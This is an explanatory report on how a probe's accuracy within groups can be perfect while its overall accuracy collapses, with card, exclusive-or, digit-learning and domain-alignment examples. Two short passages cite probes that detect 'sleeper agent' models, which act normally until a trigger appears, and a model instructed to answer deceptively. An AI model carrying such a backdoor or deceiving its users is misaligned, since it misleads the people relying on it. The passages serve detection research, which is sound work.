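# Conditional versus marginal evaluation of probes: how accuracy can be perfect within every group and collapse overall

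## What do accuracy within groups and accuracy overall measure?

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property of an input from a neural network's internal activity. For example, to test whether a language model's internal activity reflects grammar, researchers can record the numbers the model computes for the nouns in many sentences, then train a probe to tell subjects from objects using only those numbers. If the probe does well on sentences outside its training set, the numbers carry information about grammatical role. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, counts probes among the most widely used tools in the field.

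A probe's score depends on which examples are scored together. Overall (or marginal) accuracy scores all examples at once. Within-group (or conditional) accuracy groups the examples by some outside label, such as the language of the sentence, and scores each group separately. A property can be perfectly readable in every group and still be unreadable when the groups are mixed.

### Representations and probes

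The representation of an input, R, is the vector of activations that the network computes for it, an ordered list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each layer produces a new representation, so whoever runs a probe has to pick a layer. A representation is a point in a space with one axis per number, and directions in that space sometimes have a meaning. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from early word models, where the step from "king" to "queen" was roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman". This suggests a single direction for gender.

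A linear probe relies on such a direction. It multiplies each number in R by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and predicts "subject" if the total, w·R + b, is above zero and "object" otherwise. The property it predicts is its target, Y. Training finds weights w and a constant b that give few errors on labelled examples, without changing the network.

A probe has thousands of adjustable weights and can fit its training examples by accident, so only its score on held-out examples counts. Li and Kim (2026) followed the usual routine in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* to test whether 25 language models represent grammatical and ungrammatical sentences differently. They drew 1,600 sentences at random from a set of 2,000, averaged the representations of the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences separately, and took the difference between the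 two averages as w. They scored this probe on the remaining 400 sentences and repeated the procedure 100 times. They also fitted probes to the same sentences with shuffled labels, and counted a probe as successful only if it beat the shuffled version significantly and by at least 5%.

A nonlinear probe is usually a small neural network with one or more hidden layers between R and the answer. Its boundary between the two answers can bend, unlike the flat boundary of a linear probe. For example, a small network easily learns to tell whether two numbers in R have the same sign, which no linear probe can do. Ferreira, Rozanova and colleagues (2021) note in *Does My Representation Capture X?* that a linear probe can reach high accuracy only if the relation between representation and target is linear.

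A more flexible probe may learn the task itself, so its accuracy may depend little on the representation. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a check that Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019. They gave the examples random labels, which a probe can only memorise, and subtracted the accuracy on this control task from the accuracy on the real one. The difference tended to be much larger for linear probes than for nonlinear ones. This is a good reason to start with linear probes, but a linear probe's failure still doesn't show what a better probe would find.

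### One property in many languages

Grammatical role is a convenient example. In "The nurse thanked the driver", the nurse is the subject and the driver is the object. In *Deep Subjecthood*, Papadimitriou et al. (2021) took 1,012 subjects and 1,012 objects from each of 24 languages and ran the sentences through Multilingual BERT, a language model trained on text in many languages. For each language and each of 13 layers, they trained a separate probe, a small network with 64 hidden units, to tell subjects from objects. In the best layers, roughly the seventh to the tenth, accuracy was above 90% for most languages.

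Those are within-group accuracies, and the language is the group label, G. The researchers know each sentence's language from the collection it came from, so they don't need to infer it from R. To measure overall accuracy, one would mix the nouns from all 24 languages, train one probe on them without the language labels, and score it on a held-out mixture.

"Within-group accuracy" can be measured in several ways. One can train a separate probe for each language, share the weights w but give each language its own threshold b, or count a shared probe's correct answers separately for each language. In the last case, overall accuracy is the average of the within-group accuracies, weighted by group size, so the two can't disagree. A wide gap between them can appear only if the language label was used to fit the probe or set its threshold.

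Papadimitriou and colleagues also tested each probe on the languages it had not trained on. At layer 10, the average over all pairs of languages was 82.61%. This score measures transfer rather than overall accuracy, because each probe learned from only one language. But it means the boundary between subject and object lies in much the same place for most of these languages, so a single probe trained on the mixture would probably do well.

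### Why guessing scores differently

Belinkov asks whether a hypothetical probe score of 87.8 is high or low. To answer, we need something to compare it with. The simplest comparison is the chance level, which is the score you would get without the representation by always giving the most common answer in the set being scored.

Papadimitriou and colleagues balanced their data, so chance is 50% both within each language and overall. Few datasets are this balanced. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 nouns from each of two languages, with 950 subjects in language A and 950 objects in language B. Half of all the nouns are subjects, so always guessing the same role scores 50% overall. Within either language, always guessing the more common role scores 95%. A within-language accuracy of 95% is therefore no evidence about the representation R, while an overall accuracy of 80% is evidence that R carries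 some information, though perhaps only about which language a noun comes from.

Imbalance always pushes in this direction. In each group, the group's own favourite answer is at least as common as the answer that is the favourite overall, so the average of the within-group chance levels can never fall below overall chance:

Σ P(g) · max P(y | g) ≥ max P(y),

where the sum runs over the groups g and each maximum over the answers y. Someone who compares a within-group accuracy with the overall chance level will therefore tend to see information where there is none.

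Some groups can also be at or below their own chance level even when the average is good. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) includes a case in which a separate linear probe was trained for each of 17 languages to tell correct from incorrect subject-verb agreement in the multilingual model XGLM-1.7B. The probes for four of the languages scored at or below chance.

A common way around the problem is to use AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Before a probe gives an answer, it computes a score, such as w·R + b. AUROC is the probability that a randomly drawn positive example (here, a subject) scores higher than a randomly drawn negative one (an object), counting ties as half. In language A, a probe that ignores R gives every noun the same score, so all 950 × 50 = 47,500 pairs are ties and its AUROC is 0.5, even though its accuracy is 95%. Chance AUROC is 0.5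 whatever the proportions of the two answers.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not on the threshold. A probe can rank every subject above every object, for an AUROC of 1, and still misclassify half the nouns because b is badly set. This is often acceptable for detection, since the user can choose a threshold later. Barez and colleagues describe a linear probe that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 for "sleeper agent" models, which behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. The probe separated triggered from ordinary inputs with an AUROC above 0.99.

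### Information in bits

Accuracy and AUROC both belong to a particular probe. Information theory offers quantities that belong to the representation and the target themselves. The starting point is entropy, which measures uncertainty:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y).

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin with two heads has an entropy of 0. A coin that lands heads 95% of the time has an entropy of about 0.29 bits, because the result is nearly certain.

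Mutual information is the uncertainty about Y that disappears, on average, when one learns R:

I(R;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|R).

Let Y be the toss of a fair coin and R a witness's report of it. The mutual information between R and Y is 1 bit if the witness is always right, about 0.71 bits if the witness is wrong at random 5% of the time, and zero if the witness watched a different coin. When mutual information is zero, no probe can beat a constant guess. But positive mutual information doesn't guarantee that a probe can beat one. In language A, a clue might lower the probability of "subject" from 95% to 70% for some nouns. The clue carries information, but "subject" is still the best guess for every noun, so accuracy doesn't change.

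Conditional mutual information is what R adds for someone who already knows G:

I(R;Y|G) = H(Y|G) − H(Y|R,G).

Conditional mutual information can be smaller than ordinary mutual information. If two witnesses, R and G, both report a fair coin toss correctly, R's report carries 1 bit about the toss on its own, but 0 bits for someone who has already heard G. The same thing happens in the two-language sample if the representation R reveals only the language of a noun. R then carries 0.71 bits about grammatical role, enough for an overall accuracy of 95%, but 0 bits once the language is known.

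The conditional information I(R;Y|G) can also be larger than I(R;Y). In *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*, Hewitt imagines a box that solves logic puzzles but writes its solutions in two invented words, "blep" and "fren", in place of 1 and 0. The maker of each box flipped a fair coin, with result G, to decide which word stands for which digit. Suppose the correct digit Y is 1 half the time. Over many such boxes, "blep" goes with 1 exactly as often as with 0, so the word R carries 0 bits about Y. For someone who knows G, the word determines the digit, so I(R;Y|G) is 1 bit.

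### Presence, readability and use

People cite probe scores to support claims of quite different strength: that a representation contains information about a property, that a given kind of probe can read that information, or that the network uses it.

A property Y is present in a representation R if I(R;Y) is above zero. This is a weak claim about a network, because it ignores the work needed to extract the information. Deterministic processing cannot create information, so the raw text of a sentence holds at least as much information about grammatical role as any layer the network computes from it. Hewitt concludes that mutual information is a poor foundation for probing, which should measure how much easier the network has made the property to extract. Pimentel and colleagues had argued in 2020 that the whole purpose of probing is to estimate mutual information, and that one should therefore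 use the strongest probe available. I think the choice depends on what one wants to know. Hewitt's measure can't show whether a property has gone from a representation altogether, because that is a question about presence.

Readability is always relative to a family of probes. Xu and colleagues formalized this in 2020 as V-information, where V is the family. A probe's loss is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gives to the correct answer. The information in R that V can use is the amount by which the lowest loss in V falls when the probes gain access to R. If V contains every possible function, this equals ordinary mutual information.

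Hewitt's method, conditional probing, measures how much a representation R adds to what a probe can read from a baseline. It compares a probe given only the baseline with one given both the baseline and R. In Hewitt's illustration, the task is to tag parts of speech and the baseline is the word itself, out of context. The baseline yields 75% accuracy on a sentence where "record" occurs both as a noun and as a verb. The representation encodes the part of speech only for words in an unusual role, so it scores 25% by itself. Yet it adds 25 points to the baseline because it covers exactly the cases the baseline misses. The word's identity serves as a group label here. In a linear probe, the label's weights only add a constant for each group, so the probe gets a separate threshold per group but not a separate direction.

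A probe's failure to find a property is only weak evidence that the property is absent. Lee and colleagues point to White and colleagues (2021), whose nonlinear probe recovered the syntactic structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages. A successful probe also has limits. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of networks that control robots, calls a property weakly decodable if a probe finds it in data like the probe's training data, and strongly decodable only if the same probe still works, without retraining, after the inputs that the property depends on are altered.

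Neither result shows that the network uses the information. Showing that requires intervening on the network. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a truthfulness probe in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which had instructions to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They broke the model's activations down into many component features and ranked these twice, once by how closely each lined up with the probe's weights and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to it. Only 12 of the top 100 features appeared on both lists. Removing features that ranked high on both flipped the model's answer on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. This is one probe in one model, but the order of the results held across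 five repetitions and on held-out data.

Within-group and overall accuracy both come from applying probes to recorded activations, without intervening on the network. A gap between them is evidence about whether information is present in the activations and whether it is readable. The rest of this report is about those two questions.

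## How can every group be perfect while the whole fails?

A probe that classifies every noun correctly in each language makes no errors overall, so it is puzzling that a property could be perfectly readable within each group but unreadable when the groups are combined.

To make this exact, let f be a fixed decision rule, which gives one answer f(R) for each representation R. Its overall accuracy is the average of its accuracies in the groups, weighted by each group's share of the examples:

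P(f(R) = Y) = Σ P(g) · P(f(R) = Y | G = g).

The formula counts correct answers group by group. For example, a rule that gets 90% of 3,000 nouns right in language A and 50% of 1,000 nouns right in language B gets 2,700 + 500 = 3,200 of the 4,000 nouns right, or 80%. An average can't fall below its smallest term, so no fixed rule can score 100% in each group and 50% overall.

When two accuracies disagree like this, the perfect score belongs to a different rule, f(R, G), which also depends on the group label. The averaging formula holds for that rule too, so it would also score 100% on the whole dataset, while every rule that uses only R fails there.

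A rule with access to the group label can't do worse than one without it, because it can always ignore the label. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *To Split or Not to Split*, compare "split" classifiers, one for each group, with a single "group-blind" classifier. They show that splitting never harms the average performance in any group when the true distribution of the data is known. With limited data, splitting can harm performance, because a classifier trained on a small group may overfit. If within-group accuracy is below overall accuracy, the separate probes probably had too few examples.

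### How the group label enters

The most obvious way to use the label is to train a separate probe for each group, as Papadimitriou and colleagues did for their 24 languages. These probes may have nothing in common. The direction that means "subject" in one language could mean "object" in another, and both probes would still score 100%.

A lighter use of the label keeps one direction w for all groups but gives each group its own threshold. This helps when the groups have shifted score levels, so that a typical object in one language scores higher than a typical subject in another. Subtracting each group's average representation μ_g before probing has the same effect, since

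w·(R − μ_g) + b = w·R + (b − w·μ_g).

Centring looks like routine preprocessing, so it is easy to overlook that it uses the group label.

A probe can also take the label as an extra input, as in conditional probing. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to the language models ELMo and RoBERTa, with a word's context-free vector as the baseline. The usual comparison trains one probe on the baseline and another on the representation alone, and it showed information about parts of speech fading in RoBERTa's later layers. Adding the label, in this case the word, as an input changed that conclusion, because the information that the word alone didn't provide lasted much deeper into the network.

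The label can also shorten the list of possible answers. Suppose a classifier gives each of the ten digits a score for a handwritten image. If we know that the image shows a 0 or a 1, we only compare those two scores, even if 7 scored higher than both. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022) do this in *Three types of incremental learning* by setting the probability of every digit outside the group to zero.

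Finally, the group label can determine which examples are compared. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to remove sensitive attributes from image representations, computes a conditional AUROC that counts only pairs from the same group. The probe's score can be the same fixed function of R for both the conditional and the pooled AUROC. The averaging formula still doesn't rule out a low pooled AUROC when every within-group AUROC is perfect, because AUROC is an average over pairs of examples, and the pooled version includes pairs from different groups, which no within-group AUROC covers.

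### Sixteen cards: the label supplies what is missing

As an example, the jack, queen, king and ace of each suit make 16 equally likely cards. The target Y is the card's full name, such as "queen of hearts". The group label G is the suit, so there are 4 groups of 4 cards, and a card's rank is its position within its group.

Suppose a representation keeps only the rank. If it encodes "queen", four cards are equally likely, so the best guess is right 25% of the time, compared with 6.25% (1 in 16) by chance. But if we also know the card is a heart, only the queen of hearts fits. Accuracy within each suit is therefore 100%, compared with 25% by chance.

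Now suppose a representation keeps only the suit. If it encodes "hearts", four cards are equally likely, so overall accuracy is again 25%. Within the hearts, the representation is the same for all four cards, so accuracy stays at 25%, which is chance.

The confusion matrices show how two such different representations get the same overall score. Each row is a true card and each column a guess, with the suits in the order hearts, spades, diamonds, clubs. A "#" marks a guess the probe makes 25% of the time, assuming it picks at random among equally likely cards, and a dot marks a guess it never makes.

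```
     Keeps only the rank     Keeps only the suit
     H    S    D    C        H    S    D    C
     JQKA JQKA JQKA JQKA     JQKA JQKA JQKA JQKA
HJ   #... #... #... #...     #### .... .... ....
HQ   .#.. .#.. .#.. .#..     #### .... .... ....
HK   ..#. ..#. ..#. ..#.     #### .... .... ....
HA   ...# ...# ...# ...#     #### .... .... ....
```

SJ   #... #... #... #...     .... #### .... ....
SQ   .#.. .#.. .#.. .#..     .... #### .... ....
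SK   ..#. ..#. ..#. ..#.     .... #### .... ....
SA   ...# ...# ...# ...#     .... #### .... ....

DJ   #... #... #... #...     .... .... #### ....
DQ   .#.. .#.. .#.. .#..     .... .... #### ....
DK   ..#. ..#. ..#. ..#.     .... .... #### ....
DA   ...# ...# ...# ...#     .... .... #### ....

CJ   #... #... #... #...     .... .... .... ####
CQ   .#.. .#.. .#.. .#..     .... .... .... ####
CK   ..#. ..#. ..#. ..#.     .... .... .... ####
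CA   ...# ...# ...# ...#     .... .... .... ####
```

Correct guesses lie on the diagonal from top left to bottom right. Every cell on that diagonal is 25% in both matrices, but the errors are in different places. The probe confuses the queen of hearts with the other queens when it has only the rank, and with the other hearts when it has only the suit.

Restricting the answers to the true suit means keeping only the four blocks along the diagonal and rescaling each row to sum to 100%. Each block in the left matrix then has 100% on its diagonal and 0% elsewhere, while each block in the right matrix is still uniform.

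The probe on the left could also break ties by always answering "heart". It would be right about every heart and wrong about every other card, giving group accuracies of 100%, 0%, 0% and 0%. Their average is still 25%, as the averaging formula requires.

Two more representations complete the picture, one that keeps nothing and one that keeps everything:

| The representation keeps | Within-group accuracy | Overall accuracy |
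|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% | 6.25% |
| The suit | 25% | 25% |
| The rank | 100% | 25% |
| The suit and the rank | 100% | 100% |

Knowing only the suit gives the same overall accuracy as knowing only the rank. Within a group, knowing only the rank gives the same accuracy as knowing the whole card, so a representation can lose the suit without lowering within-group accuracy. Measuring information in bits doesn't distinguish the suit from the rank either, unless we condition on the group. The card's name has an entropy of 4 bits, and the suit and the rank each carry 2 of them. Once the suit is known, the rank still adds 2 bits and the suit adds none.

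This split between group and position is a central problem in continual learning, where a network learns one task after another and tends to forget the earlier ones. The tasks are often groups of classes, such as the digits 0 and 1, then 2 and 3. Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*, write the probability of a full label as a product. For the queen of hearts it is

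P(queen of hearts | R) = P(queen | R, hearts) · P(hearts | R).

If R keeps the rank, this is 1 × 1/4, and if R keeps the suit, it is 1/4 × 1. The formula holds only when each label belongs to one group, which is true of cards but not of grammatical roles, since every language has both subjects and objects.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The loss on the full label is then 0 + 2 bits for the rank and 2 + 0 bits for the suit. Kim and colleagues prove that the whole has a low loss if both parts do, and that it can have a low loss only if both parts can. The accuracies of the parts don't determine the accuracy of the whole, because the errors may overlap. If a probe picks the right suit 90% of the time and the right rank within the true suit 90% of the time, it can name the right card anywhere from 80% to 90% of the time.

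### The same pattern in handwritten digits

van de Ven and colleagues measured a close counterpart of the card example. They divided the ten digits of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, at random into five pairs and trained a network on one pair at a time. They used three kinds of test, and two of them correspond to within-group and overall accuracy. In one, the network knew the pair and had to choose between its two digits. In the other, it had to choose among all ten. They repeated each experiment 20 times with several methods for preventing forgetting, of which these are two, along with a network that saw all the digits together:

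| Training method | Pair known (chance 50%) | All ten digits (chance 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Elastic weight consolidation | 99.06% | 20.64% |
| Deep generative replay | 99.50% | 90.35% |
| All digits at once | 99.67% | 98.17% |

Elastic weight consolidation slows down changes to the weights that mattered for earlier pairs. Deep generative replay mixes in artificial images of earlier digits. Their accuracies differ by less than half a point when the pair is known, but by almost 70 points when it isn't. Anyone who saw only the results with the pair known would conclude that both methods had solved the problem.

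The 20.64% is close to what a network would score if it could tell the two digits of every pair apart but had to guess the pair, or if it recognised the last pair perfectly and always answered with one of those two digits. Only the confusion matrix could show which happened. van de Ven and colleagues suggest that methods of this kind fail because the network has no way to compare digits that never appeared together in training. A network can learn to distinguish 2 from 3, and still distinguish 0 from 1, without learning to distinguish 1 from 2.

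These numbers may not show the same effect as the card example, for two reasons. The researchers trained a separate network for each test, so the columns score different representations. Part of such a gap can also come from having more answers to choose from. In the same study's experiment with 100 classes of everyday images, split into ten groups of ten, even a network trained on all the classes at once had an accuracy of 78.78% within groups but 49.78% when choosing among all 100. With elastic weight consolidation, accuracy fell from 76.34% to 8.24%, close to a tenth of the within-group score, as expected if the network had to guess the group.

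In the third test with the digits, the network had to classify an image as the first or second digit of its pair without being told the pair. This is like naming a card's rank without being told its suit, which a representation that keeps the rank would allow perfectly in the card example. Elastic weight consolidation scored only 63.03%, and *Three scenarios for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2019) had reported a similar 63.95% from an earlier version of the experiment. Digits differ from cards because 0 and 2 have no common feature that marks them both as "first", so a network more or less has to recognise the digit to answer correctly.

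Knowing the group can still help a researcher isolate one kind of failure. *Why Do Neural Networks Forget* (2026) tests networks with and without the task label and argues that, when each task has its own output layer and the task is known, any drop in accuracy must come from changes deeper in the network. *On the Discrimination and Consistency for Exemplar-Free Class Incremental Learning* (2025) starts from the same product formula as Kim and colleagues, but its goal is a network that works without the task label. It warns that building separate models and relying on standard methods to detect unfamiliar inputs leaves the tasks isolated.

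### Exclusive-or: the label supplies the key

In the card example, a representation that keeps only the rank still raises overall accuracy from 6.25% to 25%. The collapse can be more complete. Let Y and G be the results of two independent tosses of a fair coin, written as 0 or 1, and let R be their exclusive-or, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. There are four equally likely cases:

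| G | Y | R |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

When R is 1, Y is 1 in one case and 0 in the other, and the same goes for R = 0. R therefore says nothing about Y on its own. But in the group G = 0, Y always equals R, and in the group G = 1, Y is always the opposite of R. Since R and the answer are both single bits, there are only four fixed rules to try:

| Rule | Accuracy when G = 0 | Accuracy when G = 1 | Overall accuracy |
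|---|---|---|---|
| Answer R | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Answer the opposite of R | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Always answer 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always answer 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Someone who knows G can use the first rule in one group and the second rule in the other, and always be right. Hewitt's puzzle box with the two invented words works the same way. In discussing privacy, he and his colleagues use the exclusive-or to show that a representation can be statistically independent of a sensitive attribute and still reveal it to anyone who has the other label.

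The overall score is exactly 50% because the groups are the same size. If G were 0 in 95% of cases, the rule "answer R" would score 95% overall, and its score of 0% in the small group would be easy to miss.

R is like an encrypted copy of Y, and G is the key. Enough computation could decrypt the document that Hewitt and colleagues use as an example, but it can't recover Y from an exclusive-or with a fair coin. Without G, each value of R is equally likely for both values of Y, so a more flexible probe or a larger dataset wouldn't help. Wang and colleagues prove a more general version of this limit. Separate classifiers help most when the two groups have similar inputs but different rules connecting those inputs to the answer, and then no classifier that ignores group can do well in both. Exclusive-or is the extreme case because R is 0 and 1 equally often in each group and the rules are opposites.

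The label plays a different part in each example. In the card example, the label is the suit, which is half of the card's name. Knowing the suit alone raises accuracy from 6.25% to 25%, and it supplies the half that a rank-only representation lacks. In the exclusive-or example, neither the label nor R alone helps predict Y, but together they determine it.

This is also why the amount of information in a representation can be a poor guide to a probe's accuracy. *When Does Less Information Pay?* (Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues, 2026) lists all 15 ways to group four equally likely states, each labelled with two bits, and gives the best possible accuracy for each grouping. A representation that keeps only the exclusive-or retains 1 bit about the state but scores 50% on either of the original bits, while one that only separates the state 10 from the other three retains 0.81 bits and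 scores 75% on both. The study is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, but its table is small enough to check by hand.

A linear probe that gets the label as an extra input can solve the card example but not the exclusive-or. For the cards, it can give each card one point for the right suit and one for the right rank, and only the true card gets two points. For the exclusive-or, it computes w·R + v·G + b, so G can move the threshold but can't reverse the sign of w. The best such rule scores 75%, for instance by answering 1 unless R and G are both 0. Logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear probe, wouldn't find that rule. Since Y is uncorrelated with R and with G, it would set both weights to zero and give each answer a probability of 50%.

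A linear version of conditional probing would therefore measure no gain from R, although R adds a full bit for someone who knows G. He and colleagues point out that their linear probe applies one direction to both groups even when it receives the group label. They also train small neural networks, which can learn a different rule for each group.

Training a probe in one group and scoring it in another shows whether the rule is reversed between them. A probe trained to read the rank of hearts would also read the rank of spades correctly, but in the exclusive-or example, a probe trained where G = 0 would be wrong every time where G = 1. Papadimitriou and colleagues tested their probes on other languages and found a high average score, so the rule for telling subjects from objects can't be reversed in most of those language pairs.

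## Under what conditions do the two accuracies diverge?

A trained probe can fail because the representation lacks the information or because the probe is a poor one. We can rule out the second explanation by considering the best possible decoder, which uses the true probabilities to choose the most likely answer every time. No probe can be more accurate, so any gap between this decoder's within-group and overall accuracy comes from the representation and the data.

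Without the group label, the best decoder sees a representation r, picks the answer y with the highest probability P(y|r), and is right with exactly that probability. Its overall accuracy is the average over all examples, written E:

A_overall = E[max_y P(y|R)].

With the group label, it can pick a different answer for each group:

A_within = E[max_y P(y|R,G)].

### Why the label never hurts

Suppose 60% of the nouns with a certain representation r come from language A and 40% from language B. In language A, 90% of these nouns are subjects, and in language B, 20% are. A decoder that is given the language predicts "subject" in A and "object" in B, and is right 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 80% = 86% of the time. A decoder that isn't given the language has to make the same prediction for all of them. The better prediction is "subject", which is right 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 20% = 62% of the time.

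The same reasoning works for any r. Since P(y|r) is the average of P(y|r,g) over the groups, weighted by P(g|r),

max_y P(y|r) ≤ Σ P(g|r) · max_y P(y|r,g).

For each representation, overall accuracy depends on a single answer for all groups, while within-group accuracy depends on the best answer for each group. Averaging over all representations gives A_overall ≤ A_within.

The two accuracies are equal exactly when, for every r, some single answer is a best answer in every group where r occurs. The groups can still differ a lot in how often that answer is right. If 70% of the nouns from language B were subjects, "subject" would be the best answer in both languages, and both decoders would be right 82% of the time. Knowing the language would change how confident the decoder should be, but not its answers.

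### When every group is perfect

Within-group accuracy is 100% exactly when R and G together determine the target, so that Y = f(R,G) for some rule f. Overall accuracy is then also 100% unless some representation r occurs in two groups with a different correct answer in each, as "queen" did in the card example and 1 did in the exclusive-or.

Overall accuracy can't fall arbitrarily far in this situation. A decoder can guess the group from R and then apply that group's rule. Whenever the guess is right, the answer is right too, so

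A_overall ≥ E[max_g P(g|R)].

The right-hand side is the best possible accuracy at predicting the group from R. It is at least the share of the largest group, because one can always guess that group. With two groups, accuracy can therefore be perfect within each and 50% overall only if the groups are equally large and R contains no information about which group an example belongs to. If we added to the exclusive-or representation a number that matched the correct group 90% of the time, overall accuracy would rise from 50% to 90%.

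Overall accuracy can be well above this floor when several groups share a rule. With 24 equally large languages and a representation that contains no information about the language, the floor is 1/24, or about 4%. But if 18 of the languages use one rule for telling subjects from objects and the other 6 use the opposite rule, the majority's rule is right 75% of the time.

A version of the floor also holds when the groups are not perfect. The decoder that guesses the group first can go wrong only if its guess is wrong or if the true group's rule would have been wrong anyway. The gap therefore can't exceed the error rate at naming the group:

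A_within − A_overall ≤ 1 − A_group.

Such a two-step probe is easy to build in practice. If separate probes average 98% accuracy and another probe predicts the group correctly 95% of the time, then sending each example to the probe for its predicted group gives an overall accuracy of at least 93%. If the group can be determined perfectly from R, an unrestricted probe has no gap between the two accuracies.

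Wang and colleagues give upper and lower bounds on the gap for two groups, again assuming that R and G fix the answer. The gap is at most the smaller group's share of the examples multiplied by the fraction of that group's examples on which the two rules disagree. If the smaller group makes up 30% of the examples and the rules are opposites, the gap is at most 30 percentage points. For the lower bound, they subtract the total variation distance between the groups' distributions of R from the fraction of disagreements before multiplying. This distance is 0 if R has the same distribution in both groups and 1 if the groups never share a representation. With a distance of 0.2, the gap in this example is at least 0.3 × (1 − 0.2), or 24 percentage points.

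These bounds shrink with the size of the smaller group, so the gap may be small even when the classifier fails completely on that group. Wang and colleagues therefore mainly score a classifier by its accuracy on its worst group. If the groups have identical distributions but opposite rules, that score drops by 50 points whatever the group sizes.

### Aligning two domains

Some training methods deliberately make the group unreadable from the network's representations. In domain adaptation, researchers have labelled examples from one domain, or data source, and want a classifier that also works in a second domain where they have no labels. A popular approach trains the network until its representations have the same distribution in both domains, in the hope that a classifier that works in the first will then work in the second.

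Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give a small counterexample in which each input is a single number:

| | Domain A | Domain B |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, spread evenly | −1 to 0 | 1 to 2 |
| The answer is 1 if the input is | above −1/2 | below 3/2 |
| Shift that aligns the domains | add 1 | subtract 1 |
| Representations after the shift | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
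| The answer is 1 if the representation is | above 1/2 | at or below 1/2 |

Before the shift, a classifier that answers 1 between −1/2 and 3/2 makes no errors in either domain. After the shift, each domain can still be classified perfectly on its own with a threshold at 1/2. But the correct answers in the two domains are now opposite at every point, so any single classifier is wrong about each point in exactly one domain, and its two error rates sum to 1. A classifier with a 2% error rate in domain A has a 98% error rate in domain B. With equally many examples from each domain, every classifier has an overall accuracy of 50%.

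The shift merges inputs that had different answers. For example, −0.75 and 1.25 both become 0.25, although the answer is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. Before the shift, these cases differed in sign because domain A was negative and domain B was positive.

One classifier can still be perfect across both domains when the representation loses the domain. If we flipped domain B as well as shifting it, replacing each input x by 2 − x, the representations would again run from 0 to 1 in both domains, but the answer would now be 1 above 1/2 in both. One classifier would then be perfect, even though the domain would be as unreadable as before. A readable group is therefore sufficient to rule out a gap but not necessary, because each r may have the same answer in every group.

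Zhao and colleagues show that the error in the second domain is at most the sum of the error in the first, a distance between the two distributions, and the amount by which the two domains' labeling rules disagree. Training and alignment reduce the first two terms but may increase the third.

Zhao and colleagues also prove that perfect alignment must cause errors when the domains contain the answers in different proportions. If R has the same distribution in both domains, any classifier that uses R predicts "subject" equally often in both. Suppose that 95% of the nouns are subjects in one language and 5% in the other. The classifier's error rates in the two languages must then sum to at least 90%, so its overall accuracy is at most 55% if both languages contribute equally many nouns. The general theorem uses a different measure of distance and gives a weaker lower limit on that sum, about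 36%. They acknowledge that their bound isn't always the tightest. It is zero in their own counterexample, because both domains are half ones and half zeros.

The two accuracies can diverge even when the two languages' rules have the same direction and differ only in threshold. Suppose R runs evenly from 0 to 1 in both languages, and subjects lie below 0.95 in one and below 0.05 in the other. Accuracy is 100% within each language when each has its own threshold, but a single rule based on R can reach at most 55% overall.

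Zhao and colleagues also trained an alignment method on the digit-image collections MNIST, USPS and SVHN. In each of four pairings, accuracy in the unlabelled domain rose quickly and then slowly declined, while accuracy in the labelled domain kept improving. This fits their theorem, since the collections contain the ten digits in different proportions, but ordinary overfitting to the labelled domain could produce a similar curve. The results also don't show whether the digits remained readable within the unlabelled domain, which would require a probe trained there.

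*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) also describes a problem where aligning the two domains produces a classifier that does worse than random guessing in the second, although ordinary training on the first would have worked. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) warns that learning a domain-invariant representation can introduce an error that researchers can't observe without labels from the second domain. They may see only the good accuracy in the first.

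### The same comparison in bits

Accuracy changes only when the best answer changes, while mutual information also registers changes in confidence. To compare the information overall with the information within groups, we can count what R and G together reveal about Y in two orders. Starting with R gives I(R;Y) + I(Y;G|R), and starting with G gives I(Y;G) + I(R;Y|G). Both sums are the same total, so

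I(R;Y|G) − I(R;Y) = I(Y;G|R) − I(Y;G).

The left side is the change in R's information about the target when we learn the group. The right side is the change in the group's information about the target when we learn R. If learning R makes the group more informative about the target, then learning the group makes R more informative by the same number of bits.

The table applies this to several of the examples, with equally large groups:

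| Representation | R about Y, group unknown | R about Y, group known | G about Y, R unknown | G about Y, R known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two domains before the shift | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two domains after the shift | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only the language, in the 95%/5% sample | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Only the rank of a card | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Only the suit of a card | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| The rank and the suit | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

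If Y and G are independent, I(Y;G) is zero and the right side of the identity can't be negative, so conditioning on the group can't reduce the information R gives about Y. This holds for the two domains and for any dataset with the same proportion of answers in every group, such as the balanced sets of subjects and objects from 24 languages. In such data, finding that R gives no information about Y overall doesn't determine how much it gives within the groups.

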